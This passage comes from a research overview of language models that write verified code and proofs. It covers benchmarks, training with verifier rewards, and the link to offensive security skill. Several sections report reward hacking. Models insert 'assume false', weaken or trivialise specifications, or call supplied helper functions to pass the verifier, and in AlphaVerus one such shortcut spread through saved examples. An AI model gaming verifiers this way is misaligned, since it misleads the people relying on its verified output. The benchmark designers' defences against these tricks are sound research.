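# Language models trained to write verified code and proofs, and what is known of their offensive security skill

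## Verified code, machine-checked proofs and offensive security skill

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a precise statement of what it should do. A proof covers all of a program's possible inputs, while testing tries only some of them. Tony Hoare, Edsger Dijkstra and other computer scientists worked out the underlying logic in the 1960s, and specialists have since verified an operating system kernel, a C compiler and several pieces of cryptographic software. Most software has never been verified, because the proofs take so much labour. Verifying the 8,700 lines of C in seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*).

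Language models are now bringing that cost down. Many can write a program together with a proof that a computer can check, and some research groups train models specifically for this. Over the same few years, language models have also become good at finding software flaws and using them to break in. Both kinds of work require close reasoning about what code does on inputs its author did not expect. Does training a model to verify software also make it better at attacking software?

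### The three parts of a verified program

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a verified program into a specification, an implementation and proof annotations. The specification is a formal statement of what the program must guarantee, usually made up of preconditions, which must hold before the program starts, and postconditions, which must hold when it finishes. The implementation is the code that runs. Proof annotations are text that helps a verifier complete the proof but has no effect when the program runs.

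A linear search shows all three. It goes through an array (a numbered row of values) from the front and stops at the first value equal to a target. Here it is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```
method Search(a: array<int>, target: int) returns (pos: int)
  // specification
  ensures 0 <= pos <= a.Length
  ensures pos < a.Length ==> a[pos] == target
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < pos ==> a[j] != target
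{
  // implementation
  pos := 0;
  while pos < a.Length && a[pos] != target
    // proof annotations
    invariant 0 <= pos <= a.Length
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < pos ==> a[j] != target
    decreases a.Length - pos
  {
    pos := pos + 1;
  }
}
```

Each `ensures` line is a postcondition, and the arrow `==>` means "implies". Positions count from zero. The first postcondition keeps the result between zero and the length of the array. The second requires any result smaller than the length to be a position that holds the target. The third rules out an earlier match, so a result equal to the length means that the target is absent. All three lines are necessary. Without the third, for example, a program that always returned the array's length without looking at any element would verify. This search needs no precondition, but a binary search, which is faster, would need one requiring the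 array to be sorted.

The two `invariant` lines are loop invariants, properties that hold before the loop starts and after every pass through it. Dafny needs them because the number of passes isn't known in advance, so it cannot check each pass separately.

Dafny derives proof obligations from the annotated program. Each is a logical statement that the verifier must prove before the program counts as verified. Ma and colleagues sort obligations into five kinds: postconditions, preconditions at each call, safety, loop invariants and termination. The search calls no other method, so it has every kind except call preconditions.

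To verify the two loop invariants, Dafny first checks that they hold when `pos` is 0. The first holds because an array's length is never negative, and the second holds because there are no positions before 0 to contradict it. Dafny then checks that a single pass through the loop preserves them. It assumes that both invariants and the loop condition are true, so `a[pos]` exists and differs from the target. After `pos` increases by one, the searched part of the array includes one more element, which is also not the target.

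The safety obligations require every array access to fall inside the array, and the loop condition reads `a[pos]` only after comparing `pos` with the length. Termination follows from the `decreases` line because the distance to the end of the array shrinks with each pass and never drops below zero. Dafny can often infer this quantity without help. To prove the postconditions, the verifier can use only the invariants and the fact that the loop condition is false when the loop ends. So either `pos` has reached the end or `a[pos]` equals the target, and the second postcondition holds in both cases. The other two postconditions repeat the invariants.

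If someone deletes the second invariant, the program remains correct but no longer verifies, because no invariant states that the loop has ruled out the earlier elements. The official Dafny guide develops its own linear search by fixing such failures. The first version has no invariants, and Dafny rejects a postcondition. Adding the invariant about earlier elements fixes that but causes a new error, because an index might be out of range. Another invariant, which bounds the index, removes this error. According to *Loop Invariants*, a tutorial for the verifier Viper, no general procedure determines which invariants a program needs. A rejected program may only lack a good annotation, but its code may also conflict with its specification, so a failed proof can reveal a bug.

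Researchers give language models two main versions of this task. In the first, the model receives correct code and its specification and writes the annotations. In the second, it receives only the specification and writes both the code and the proof. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) calls the second version vericoding.

### Automatic verifiers and proof assistants

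Dafny is an automatic verifier, a tool that turns an annotated program into proof obligations and passes them to a solver. The solver searches for values of the variables that would make an obligation false, and proves the obligation if it can show that none exist. Any values it finds may form a counterexample, a concrete program state or input that makes the claimed property false. Verus works the same way on programs in Rust, a language for low-level systems code. F* also relies on a solver, but its users can write proof steps by hand where the solver fails.

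Coq (now called Rocq), Isabelle and Lean are proof assistants, which check proofs written out step by step. The assistant displays what remains to be proved, and the user responds with a tactic, a command that breaks the current goal into simpler ones or proves it. In Lean, the search would be a definition, and its postconditions would be a separate theorem. The proof would probably use induction, with one case for the empty list and another for a list with one more element, and it would draw on library lemmas about positions and lengths. The reasoning is much the same as in the loop invariants above, but the user has to spell out far more of it.

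According to Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, more automation makes proofs faster to write but narrows the range of mathematics they can express. Some tools combine automated and manual proof. F* supports both, and Isabelle, though designed for manual proof, also has powerful automation. Still, the choice of tool changes what a language model has to produce. In Dafny a few well-chosen invariants may be enough, while in Lean the model usually has to search through tactics and lemmas to build an explicit proof. Training on Dafny and training on Lean may therefore build rather different skills, even though people call both "verification".

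### Accepting proofs from an untrusted model

Kleppmann argues that the plausible mistakes language models make do no harm when they write proofs, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. In a proof assistant, the essential checker is a small program called the kernel. Lecture notes from MIT describe Lean's kernel as the only component that users must trust, and class everything else, including code from language models, as "untrusted search". Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2025), points out that users need not rely even on that kernel, because they can export a proof and run it through checkers that other people have written.

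A very large example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Anthropic's model Claude and released in November 2026. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers certified the proof within about a day, without anyone having to follow the argument. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's standard mathematics library. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

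People did have to read the theorem's statement, and the same holds for software specifications. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious code. Even under its strictest procedure, users depend on the soundness of Lean's logic, the kernel, the surrounding tools and a correct theorem statement. Automatic verifiers require more trust, since an error in the solver or in translating code into proof obligations could let a false claim through. A model can also pass a verifier without proving the intended claim, by weakening the specification or inserting an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof. Ma and colleagues run a separate audit to catch both. Someone who accepts a proof from an untrusted model doesn't need to read the proof, but does need to read the specification and check that the model hasn't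 changed it.

### The stages of offensive skill

Offensive security skill is the ability to find vulnerabilities, turn them into working attacks, and carry out multi-step intrusions. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what it should not, and it can be very small. If the loop condition in the search used `<=` instead of `<`, a search for an absent target would read one place past the end of the array. Dafny would reject that program because a safety obligation fails. A C compiler would generally accept the equivalent code, and the program would read memory outside the array. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites industry reports in which memory-safety faults like this one make up more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities.

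Finding a vulnerability means locating an unknown flaw. Reproducing one is a more limited task, in which the model gets a description of a known flaw and has to construct an input that triggers it. CyberGym consists of 1,507 reproduction tasks drawn from real software. An attempt succeeds if the input crashes the unrepaired program but not the repaired one. When the testers withhold the description, the task becomes open-ended finding.

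Exploitation means turning a known vulnerability into an attack with a real effect, such as reading private files or taking control of a machine. A crash alone does not count. In *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the model starts with an input that triggers the vulnerability and must run code with privileges it should not have. It shows that it has succeeded by retrieving a secret value that it could not otherwise reach.

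In practice, reproducing a flaw and exploiting it overlap. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) asked security experts to rate how close each demonstration of a flaw came to a finished attack. They then gave some of these demonstrations to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an openly available model, and asked it for exploits. On the 27 tasks whose demonstrations were rated closest to a finished attack, the model succeeded 26 times with the demonstration and 15 times without it. A high score for reproduction can therefore mean quite different things, depending on which software flaws the test includes.

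Exploiting one program may be only a small part of a multi-step intrusion into an organisation. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard seven-step model, the cyber kill chain, which begins with reconnaissance and ends with the attacker's objective, such as stealing data. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, tests whether models can carry out such intrusions on simulated company networks. The hardest network so far, described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), has no deliberately planted route in, so a model has to find its own.

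### Separable skills

Two skills are separable when training can raise one without a comparable rise in the other. Almost any training that improves a model's grasp of code could slightly change its security scores, so verification and attack would still be separable if a large gain in verification brought only a slight gain in attack. Separability could also vary by stage of an attack. For instance, verification training might help a model find flaws but not help it move through a company's network. This matters to developers because a model that gains only in verification could help people secure software without adding much to the risk of misuse.

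One expectation is that skill in writing verified code and proofs improves together with offensive security skill, because both depend on understanding code and reasoning through many steps. A model that learns to prove that code has no errors would also learn to notice errors. Tan gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had no explicit security training but which Anthropic says discovered thousands of unknown vulnerabilities. Tan attributes its skill to improvements in code comprehension, step-by-step reasoning and tool use.

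The opposing view is that verification and offensive security skills are largely separable, because much of an attacker's work has no counterpart in verification. The ExploitGym paper describes exploitation as requiring precise reasoning about memory layout and machine-level behaviour while a program runs, whereas many earlier security tests mainly required reasoning about source code. Results from CyberGym point the same way. In 2025, models specially tuned for software engineering reproduced at most 2.0% of its vulnerabilities, while the general-purpose Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced 17.9%. But those specialised models were trained to repair ordinary software issues, so their low scores bear on verification training only by analogy.

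### Verification-trained and general-purpose models

A verification-trained model is a language model trained on verified code or formal proofs. Ma and colleagues produced several by training existing Qwen models with rewards computed from a verifier's output. A general-purpose model is trained for many tasks, and people use it for verification without further training. Bursuc and colleagues tested models of this kind, including versions of GPT and Claude, as their makers supplied them.

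Verification results can also improve without training. Tan distinguishes post-training, which changes the model, from scaffolding, which leaves it unchanged and surrounds it with software that splits up problems, feeds back error messages and organises repeated attempts. Scaffolding can raise a verification score considerably, but the improvement does not show how verification training affects a model's other abilities.

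The most direct way to measure how verification training affects a model's offensive skill is to give the model the same offensive tests before and after that training. Any change in the results is then plausibly an effect of the training. This comparison is rarely possible with general-purpose models. A newer one may be better at both proofs and attacks because it is larger, or because its developer trained it on more code of every kind, and developers seldom publish enough about their training data for outsiders to tell these causes apart.

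## What benchmarks of verified programming measure, and current scores

A score on a verified programming benchmark is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the program the model was given. In the most limited form of the task, the model only has to supply the proof. DafnyBench (2024) consists of 782 verified Dafny programs with their loop invariants and assertions deleted. The model has to restore enough of them for Dafny to accept the program. VeruSAGE has 849 proof-writing tasks of this kind for Rust systems code in Verus. *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (Xu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) narrows the task to a single proof obligation, called a verification condition, which the model must prove in Isabelle, Lean or Rocq.

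Bursuc and colleagues built the largest benchmark for vericoding, in which the model also writes the code. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) built a smaller one, LiveCodeBench-Pro-Dafny, from harder competition problems.

In the most open form of benchmark, the model starts from a description in ordinary language and has to write the specification as well. VERINA has tasks of this kind in Lean. *VerifyThisBench* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) takes its problems from an annual contest for human verification experts, and *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) takes most of its problems from the coding-practice site LeetCode.

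Two other papers compare these forms on the same problems. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) scores specifications, code and proofs separately and then all together. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tests models on fixing real bugs in Python projects, both with and without a correct specification.

| Benchmark | What the model writes | Language or tool | Tasks | Source of problems |
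|---|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Proof annotations | Dafny | 782 | GitHub and earlier benchmarks |
| VeruSAGE | Proofs | Verus | 849 | Rust systems code |
| Xu and colleagues' benchmark | Proof of one obligation | Isabelle, Lean, Rocq | 600 | Half C projects such as Linux, half verified algorithms and puzzles |
| Vericoding benchmark | Code and proof | Dafny, Verus, Lean | 12,504 | Coding exercises, library documentation, earlier benchmarks |
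| LiveCodeBench-Pro-Dafny | Code and proof | Dafny | 250 | Programming competitions |
| VERINA | Specification, code and proof | Lean | 189 | Algorithms, data structures, mathematical properties |
| VerifyThisBench | Specification, code and proof | Seven tools, including Dafny and Verus | 154 | Verification contests, 2011–2024 |
| VeriEquivBench | Specification, code and proof | Dafny | 2,389 | LeetCode and machine-generated problems |
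| VeriContest | Each part alone, or all of them | Verus | 1,006 | LeetCode and Codeforces |
| SWE-Proof | A bug fix, with or without its own specification | Nagini (for Python), Velvet and Lean | 500 | GitHub issues |

### The vericoding benchmark and DafnyBench

Bursuc and colleagues published their benchmark in September 2025. Of its 12,504 specifications, 3,029 are in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. Many are machine translations from one of these languages into another, and 6,174 are new. The team discarded files that did not compile or failed quality checks, which left 10,868 for testing.

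In the tests, nine general-purpose models each wrote code and a proof. If the verifier rejected them, the model received the error messages and tried again, up to five attempts in all.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The benchmark's headline rates, in the right-hand column, are well above what any one model achieved. The Lean figures also leave out 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications, of which GPT-5 alone solved 38%.

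The gap between languages remains when the problems are the same. The benchmark includes VERINA's problems in all three languages, with the specifications supplied, and at least one model solved 87% of them in Dafny, 47% in Verus and 25% in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Verus is harder partly because it distinguishes mathematical integers from fixed-size machine integers, so the model must also prove that no calculation overflows. For Lean, they point to training that concentrated on mathematics rather than code. Their set-up may also have contributed, since the models saw the state of the proof five times, while a person writing Lean sees it constantly.

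The same paper contains a widely quoted figure for progress on pure Dafny verification, from 68% to 96% in a little over a year. Both numbers refer to DafnyBench, but 68% is the score of a single model, Claude 3 Opus, in June 2024, whereas 96% is the share of problems that at least one of the nine models solved in 2025. The best single model of the nine, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 89%, which is 21 percentage points higher than Claude 3 Opus.

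In June 2026 Breen and colleagues reached 92.7% on DafnyBench with Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran the model in a loop that returned Dafny's error messages, kept notes on earlier failures and allowed up to 20 attempts. With a single attempt, the same model scored 68.5%, about the same as Claude 3 Opus two years earlier. Much of the apparent progress on DafnyBench therefore depends on how many attempts a model gets and what information it receives between them, and a comparison of two models is fair only if they had similar help. With so few tasks left unsolved, DafnyBench is also becoming less useful for distinguishing strong models.

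### Proof writing in late 2026

Feedback made an even larger difference on LiveCodeBench-Pro-Dafny. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% of its problems in one attempt, and Breen and colleagues' loop solved 56.4%. The loop solved 75% of the easy problems and 28% of the hard ones.

On VeriContest, too, GPT-5.5 was the strongest of ten models from the spring of 2026. Xie and colleagues found that, in one attempt, it wrote correct Rust code from a description for 97.5% of the problems but an adequate specification for only 57.2%. Given both the code and the specification, it produced a proof that Verus accepted for 13.8% of the problems. On a sample of 200 problems, ten independent attempts solved 20.5%, while ten rounds of repair, using the error messages from each failed proof, solved 48.5%.

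By October 2026 this part of the benchmark was nearly solved. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated all 1,007 problems in an earlier version of VeriContest from Rust into Lean. This produced 1,325 theorems, at least one per specification, and agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 proved them all. The agents could submit a proof for checking up to 40 times, but 71% of the proofs passed the first official check. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

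The researchers make the verifier they used, and their agents had worked examples and could consult other accepted proofs. To get closer to the original test, they also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the Verus version of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, without the examples or other proofs. It proved 18 at the first attempt and 49 within ten. The Verus proofs had been public since May 2026, so the model might have seen some in training. Nobody had written Lean proofs of these theorems before, so the Lean result cannot come from recalling them, although a remembered loop invariant could still have helped.

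The result holds for more than one model. On a sample of ten theorems, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 proved all ten at every level of reasoning effort, while the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none. For programs of this size, a current frontier model with access to a verifier can usually prove that correct code is correct. The low Lean scores of 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what late-2026 models can do.

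Xu and colleagues collected 600 obligations that are harder to prove, though the published scores are old. Half come from C software, including the Linux kernel and the small operating system Contiki. Human developers had already added assertions and lemmas that made the proofs easy for automatic tools, so the team removed these, then selected obligations so that a strong combination of conventional provers could solve only 22%. In January 2026 they reported that the best general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3.1, proved 1.3% in Isabelle at the first attempt and 6.3% within eight attempts. A model trained for Isabelle proofs proved 2.1% at the first attempt. Sledgehammer, a long-established Isabelle tool that passes goals to conventional provers, proved 18%.

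Many of the models' failures were elementary. More than 24% of the Isabelle proofs contained syntax errors, such as unbalanced parentheses in very long formulas. The models were from 2025 and received no error messages between attempts. Feedback made a large difference on VeriContest, so a late-2026 model working with a proof checker would probably do much better, but we don't know how much better it would do on real C code.

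### When the model also writes the specification

Scores are far lower when the model starts from a description. In 2025 Deng and colleagues tested nine models on their contest problems. The best, o3-mini, passed 3.6% at the first attempt and 9.4% after four rounds of feedback. These rates may be too high, because a pass meant only that the verification tool reported no errors. The team separately asked the model itself whether the specification matched the problem.

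Zeng and colleagues use a stricter test that does not need an expert's specification for comparison. Ordinary verification shows that the code satisfies its specification. Their test also requires Dafny to prove the reverse, that any output satisfying the postconditions is the one the code returns. A linear search whose postconditions identify the first match would pass, because they allow only one result for each input. Without the postcondition ruling out earlier matches, the search would fail, because the array's length would count as a valid answer even when the target was present. The test also rejects some reasonable specifications, such as one that accepts the position of any match, because the target may occur more than once.

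Zeng and colleagues tested three leading 2025 models on newly generated problems, with four attempts at each. GPT-5 did best, but only 2.65% of its solutions passed, and many of the passing solutions solved a simpler problem than the one described. The test can establish that code and specification agree, but both can still differ from what the user wanted.

Newer models had similar results on VeriContest's full task, which requires a correct specification, code and proof together. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 6.8% of the problems. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., November 2026) reported that several cooperating agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 scored 7.8% on the LeetCode problems alone. GPT-5.5 had scored 5.5% on those problems, but without the same opportunity to repair its mistakes.

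SWE-Proof gives the clearest evidence that specifications are now the main difficulty. In September 2026 Ma, Mikek and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real software issues. Without a verifier, its fixes passed the hidden tests for 85.0% of the issues. When the team told it to write its own specification and verify its fix against that, the rate stayed between 83.8% and 85.6%, depending on the verifier. When they supplied a correct specification, the rate rose to about 95%. Some of this gain came from the specification revealing which code to change, but that information alone raised the rate only to 88.2%.

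In a separate test, three language models acting as auditors accepted 56% of the specifications that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote. The specifications were rarely wrong about the functions they covered. More often they left out other functions that the fix had to get right, so a program could satisfy the specification without resolving the issue.

These results for the full task all come from models older than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so newer models could score higher.

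### Passing without doing the work

Weakening a supplied specification or assuming a fact without proof is easy. Replacing a postcondition with `true`, for instance, leaves nothing to prove. Dafny's `assume` statement and Lean's `sorry` placeholder let people leave a proof unfinished by accepting a fact without proof. In Dafny, writing `assume false` makes everything after it verify, because any conclusion follows from a false statement.

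Benchmark designers have fairly good defences against both. Breen and colleagues check that every original precondition and postcondition is still present, and they use a text filter to reject `assume` and similar constructs. They then use a second language model to look for subtler tricks, such as redefining a term in the specification so that it is always true. Xie and colleagues run Verus with a setting that disallows unproved assumptions. Serbanuta and colleagues require the theorem statement to match the original byte for byte, and they reject any proof that relies on axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Bursuc and colleagues also guarded against a model commenting out the specification by opening a comment before it and closing the comment after it, though no model tried this.

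These defences protect the benchmark's specifications, but those may themselves be poor. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and found that roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had specifications mistranslated from the original. Only 43% of DafnyBench's programs have specifications that fully determine what the code does, according to Zeng and colleagues' two-way test. DafnyBench was not designed to meet that standard, but a score of 92.7% on it still includes many proofs of modest claims.

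The problem is worse when the model writes its own specification, since it can pass the verifier by specifying very little. In an extreme example, Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce another team's method for generating Python code via Dafny, and ran it on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those accepted had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked such things as termination but not whether the answers were right.

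The model had copied the format of an example in its prompt and was not trying to deceive anyone. The example listed expected results for Dafny to test when the program ran, and required no general guarantee. The 99.1% figure is still misleading on its own.

Vempaty and colleagues propose a quick check that at least one postcondition refers to something defined in a separate specification file. The check is crude and rejects some meaningful postconditions while accepting some empty ones. Their system requires every verified program to pass it, but 11.5% of the fully verified programs on one Rust benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. They caution that faults in translation or in the tests could explain some of these failures.

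A more direct approach is to test the specification itself. Xie and colleagues convert postconditions into small programs, then run them to check that they accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones. They found 60 incomplete postconditions this way while building their own benchmark. One, for a problem that asks for the first and last positions of a number in a list, accepted -9 and -8 as positions. The conversion works for about 85% of the postconditions, and people have to review the rest.

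Ma, Mikek and colleagues similarly use the original bug to check their reference specifications. Each specification must reject the code from before the fix and most versions of the fixed code into which they introduce a small error.

### What the tasks leave out

Most of the programs are short. The median VeriContest solution has 33 lines of code, and Bursuc and colleagues' tasks usually need fewer than 100. Xie and colleagues excluded problems that need floating-point numbers or data structures such as priority queues, because Verus could not handle them. None of the benchmarks has tasks in F*. Xu and colleagues note that several earlier Lean benchmarks lack pointers, mutable memory and functions with side effects, which are all common in industrial code.

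The specifications also include little about speed or memory use. Breen and colleagues converted their verified solutions to Python and ran them under the original competition's time and memory limits. Only 32 of 75 verified solutions to easy problems passed, and 6 of 52 to medium problems. Every failure came from exceeding those limits, not from a wrong answer. Some of the slowness came from the conversion to Python, but the models had also chosen slow algorithms that were easier to verify.

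These benchmarks don't test whether a model can find a flaw in a program. Their designers generally start from code they know to be correct, so a proof exists and a model can assume the code is correct without hurting its score. The 74 memory-safety obligations in Xu and colleagues' set are close to a question an attacker might ask, since proving each one rules out an invalid memory access in real C code. But all 74 come from verified projects, so the right response is always a proof rather than an input that makes the program fail.

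SWE-Proof comes closest to testing whether models can find flaws. The model that writes the fix receives a description of the bug, but the auditing models have to search for errors. For each fix that had passed the hidden tests, an auditor tried to write a new test that the fix would fail and the official fix would pass. The auditors succeeded often enough to cut the unaided success rate from 85.0% to 58.2%. This is evidence that language models can find errors in plausible code, but the auditors had the official fix to compare against, which someone looking for an unknown vulnerability would not have. The benchmark also uses the auditors' findings to score the model that wrote the fix, and the errors were ordinary software faults, not specifically security ones.

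Some of the code matters for security. The vericoding benchmark has 62 tasks on arithmetic with very large numbers, simplified from functions common in cryptography. They were among the hardest in the set, and even in Dafny, with ten attempts, the best model solved 26%. Xu and colleagues include nine obligations from a program that reads X.509 certificates, which websites use to prove their identity. In both cases the model must prove that the code is correct. The main results of these benchmark papers include no score for finding or exploiting vulnerabilities.

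## Models trained to write Dafny, Verus and F* code

Little verified code is available for training language models. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution*, counted fewer than 500 Rust files on GitHub that Verus had verified. There are millions of examples of ordinary Rust code. Most training methods developed since then work around this shortage. Researchers began by fine-tuning models on human-written proofs. Later they had models write new proofs and used a verifier to select the valid ones, and since 2025 several teams have used the verifier's output as a reward in training.

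### Fine-tuning on F* proofs

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small, specialised set of examples. It suited F* because people had written many F* proofs over more than ten years. In *Towards Neural Synthesis for SMT-Assisted Proof-Oriented Programming*, Chakraborty, Ebner and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three small models, Phi-2, Orca-2 and StarCoder, on F* code. Phi-2's success rate with ten attempts per problem rose more than tenfold. Although it has only 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the fine-tuned Phi-2 slightly outperformed GPT-3.5, and the fine-tuned StarCoder outperformed GPT-4. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long obsolete, but the experiment showed that a little specialised data could make up for a large difference in size.

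*Building A Proof-Oriented Programmer That Is 64% Better Than GPT-4o* (2025) describes PoPilot, an F* model that another team trained on synthetic examples. The 64% improvement in the title is the main result. PoPilot also improved the F* output of other code models when combined with them. The team tested only F*, so the results don't show whether the gains transfer to other verifiers.

### The verifier as a filter

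Verus had no comparable stock of proofs, so Chen and colleagues built one with a method they call SAFE. They collected 45,395 short programs and had GPT-4o rewrite them in the part of Rust that Verus supports, which worked for 21,398. Language models then wrote specifications for these programs. The team checked each specification against sample outputs and kept it if it accepted at least 80% of the correct outputs and rejected at least 60% of the altered ones. They set the second threshold low because complete specifications would have been too hard to prove at the start.

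GPT-4o wrote the first proofs, running nonstop for a month and proving fewer than 20% of the programs. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeekCoder, an open model with 33 billion parameters, on those proofs and used it to write more. They kept every proof that Verus accepted, trained on the larger collection and repeated the process, ending with 9,706 verified programs after three rounds. They also paired each failed proof with Verus's error message and the correct proof that a model eventually found, which gave them 10,486 examples of how to repair a proof.

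They tested the model from each round on 139 problems with specifications written by people:

| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts | Ten attempts, then ten repairs of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a long, specialised prompt | 25.9% | 41.0% | not tested |
| After round 1 | 32.4% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| After round 2 | 42.4% | 49.6% | 65.5% |
| After round 3 | 43.2% | 54.0% | 70.5% |

The repairs account for much of the final score. With 100 fresh attempts and no repairs, the last model solved only 59.7%. (The paper's introduction gives 79.1% for the model with repairs, but its detailed tables all give 70.5%.)

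Filtering the specifications also mattered. When Chen and colleagues used unfiltered specifications in the third round, the model's one-attempt score fell to 30.2%, from 42.4% a round earlier. Weak specifications often have trivial proofs, and training on these makes a model worse at proving harder specifications.

*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) used the same kind of loop without training a model. It had Llama 3.1 70B translate Dafny programs into Verus, saved the translations that Verus accepted, and put a random selection into later prompts as examples. When a translation failed, the system scored it by how many of its functions verified and how many errors remained, then tried to repair the most promising versions. It eventually translated about 45% of 562 programs.

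In the AlphaVerus test, models wrote code and proofs for 85 functions from HumanEval, with up to 256 attempts at each. Llama solved 11.8% with a few ordinary examples in its prompt, 27.1% with the saved translations, and 32.9% with repairs added. The saved translations also raised GPT-4o from 27.1% to 37.7%. AlphaVerus changed no model's weights, so it is scaffolding rather than a verification-trained model.

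Aggarwal and colleagues saw an early case of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task, when they removed their safeguards and ran the loop on 100 programs. At first a single translation contained `assume (false)`, the same shortcut as in Dafny. The system saved that translation as a good example, later translations copied it, and soon all of them used the shortcut. After the team blocked it, the model found others, such as trivial specifications and a debugging option that permits infinite loops. One of the safeguards is a second model that looks for a trivial program, such as one returning an empty array, that satisfies the new specification. If it finds one, the system discards the translation.

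### Rewards and weak specifications

A filter keeps the successes and mostly throws the rest away. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, a program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The teams in this area mostly use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or a close variant. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt's reward *r* counts only in comparison with the others:

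```
advantage = (r - average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group
```

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the attempts at a problem earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem.

*Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) trains models to write specifications and loop invariants for working Dafny code. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion parameters on 3,000 examples, then used reinforcement learning on 4,500 more. At first they rewarded correct syntax and acceptance by the Dafny verifier. The acceptance rate rose, but the specifications got worse because the models left out whatever was difficult to prove.

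Yan and colleagues therefore added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. Dafny checks that the reference precondition implies the new one, so that the new specification covers at least the same inputs. It also checks that, for those inputs, the new postcondition implies the reference postcondition. For the linear search described earlier, a specification whose only postcondition is `0 <= pos <= a.Length` would verify, but it would fail the second check because it does not imply that `a[pos]` equals the target. With the extra reward, the acceptance rate fell slightly and the quality of the specifications stopped declining.

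The team also tested the models on DafnyComp, a set of harder programs that chain several functions together. Dafny accepted 14.0% of the largest model's specifications, compared with 8.3% after fine-tuning alone and 2.7% for the Claude model that had written the training data. These rates include weak specifications. Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning did more than improve what the models could already do. In another test, the reinforcement-trained model produced at least one new, meaningful postcondition in 128 attempts for about 8% of the programs.

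In May 2026 Tan trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 618 problems from the vericoding benchmark. Tan supplied the specifications and gave no reward to an answer that changed them, so the model could not earn reward by weakening a specification. However, some of the specifications that came with the data were already too weak, as Bursuc and colleagues had found. A program that verified earned a reward of 1, and one that only compiled earned 0.1. The average reward on problems held out of training rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

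Tan then read some of the answers. One problem's only postcondition required the result to be at least zero, and the model returned zero. Another problem came with a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Dafny correctly accepted both programs. Tan calls this specification hacking. It differs from the `assume (false)` trick because the model broke no rule. The logs covered only five held-out problems at each checkpoint, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from such answers.

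Tan next used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate the benchmark's 2,334 Dafny problems, and kept the 1,149 with faithful specifications that did not give away too much of the answer. The same kind of training on these problems raised the average reward from 0.003 to 0.247, but the reward had fallen to 0.097 by the end. Tan then trained a larger, 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that could see Dafny's errors and had up to four attempts. The share of held-out problems it verified rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. The thesis's abstract gives this gain as 9.7% to 31.1%, but 9.7% is the smaller model's final reward with one attempt.

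The larger model hardly learned to repair its mistakes. Of 90 successes in the held-out logs, 87 came on the first attempt. During training, after a failed first attempt, the model often submitted an almost empty program instead of making real changes.

Tan's analysis of GRPO helps explain why the cleaner problems were so hard to learn from. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* and makes *K* attempts, the chance that the group contains both a success and a failure is

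```
1 - p^K - (1 - p)^K
```

If a model solves a problem half the time, eight attempts have a 99% chance of including both successes and failures. If it solves the problem 2% of the time, the chance is only 15%. Removing the easy and exploitable problems made the reward more reliable but left the model with less to learn from. Giving unfinished proofs partial credit could help.

### Partial credit from the verifier

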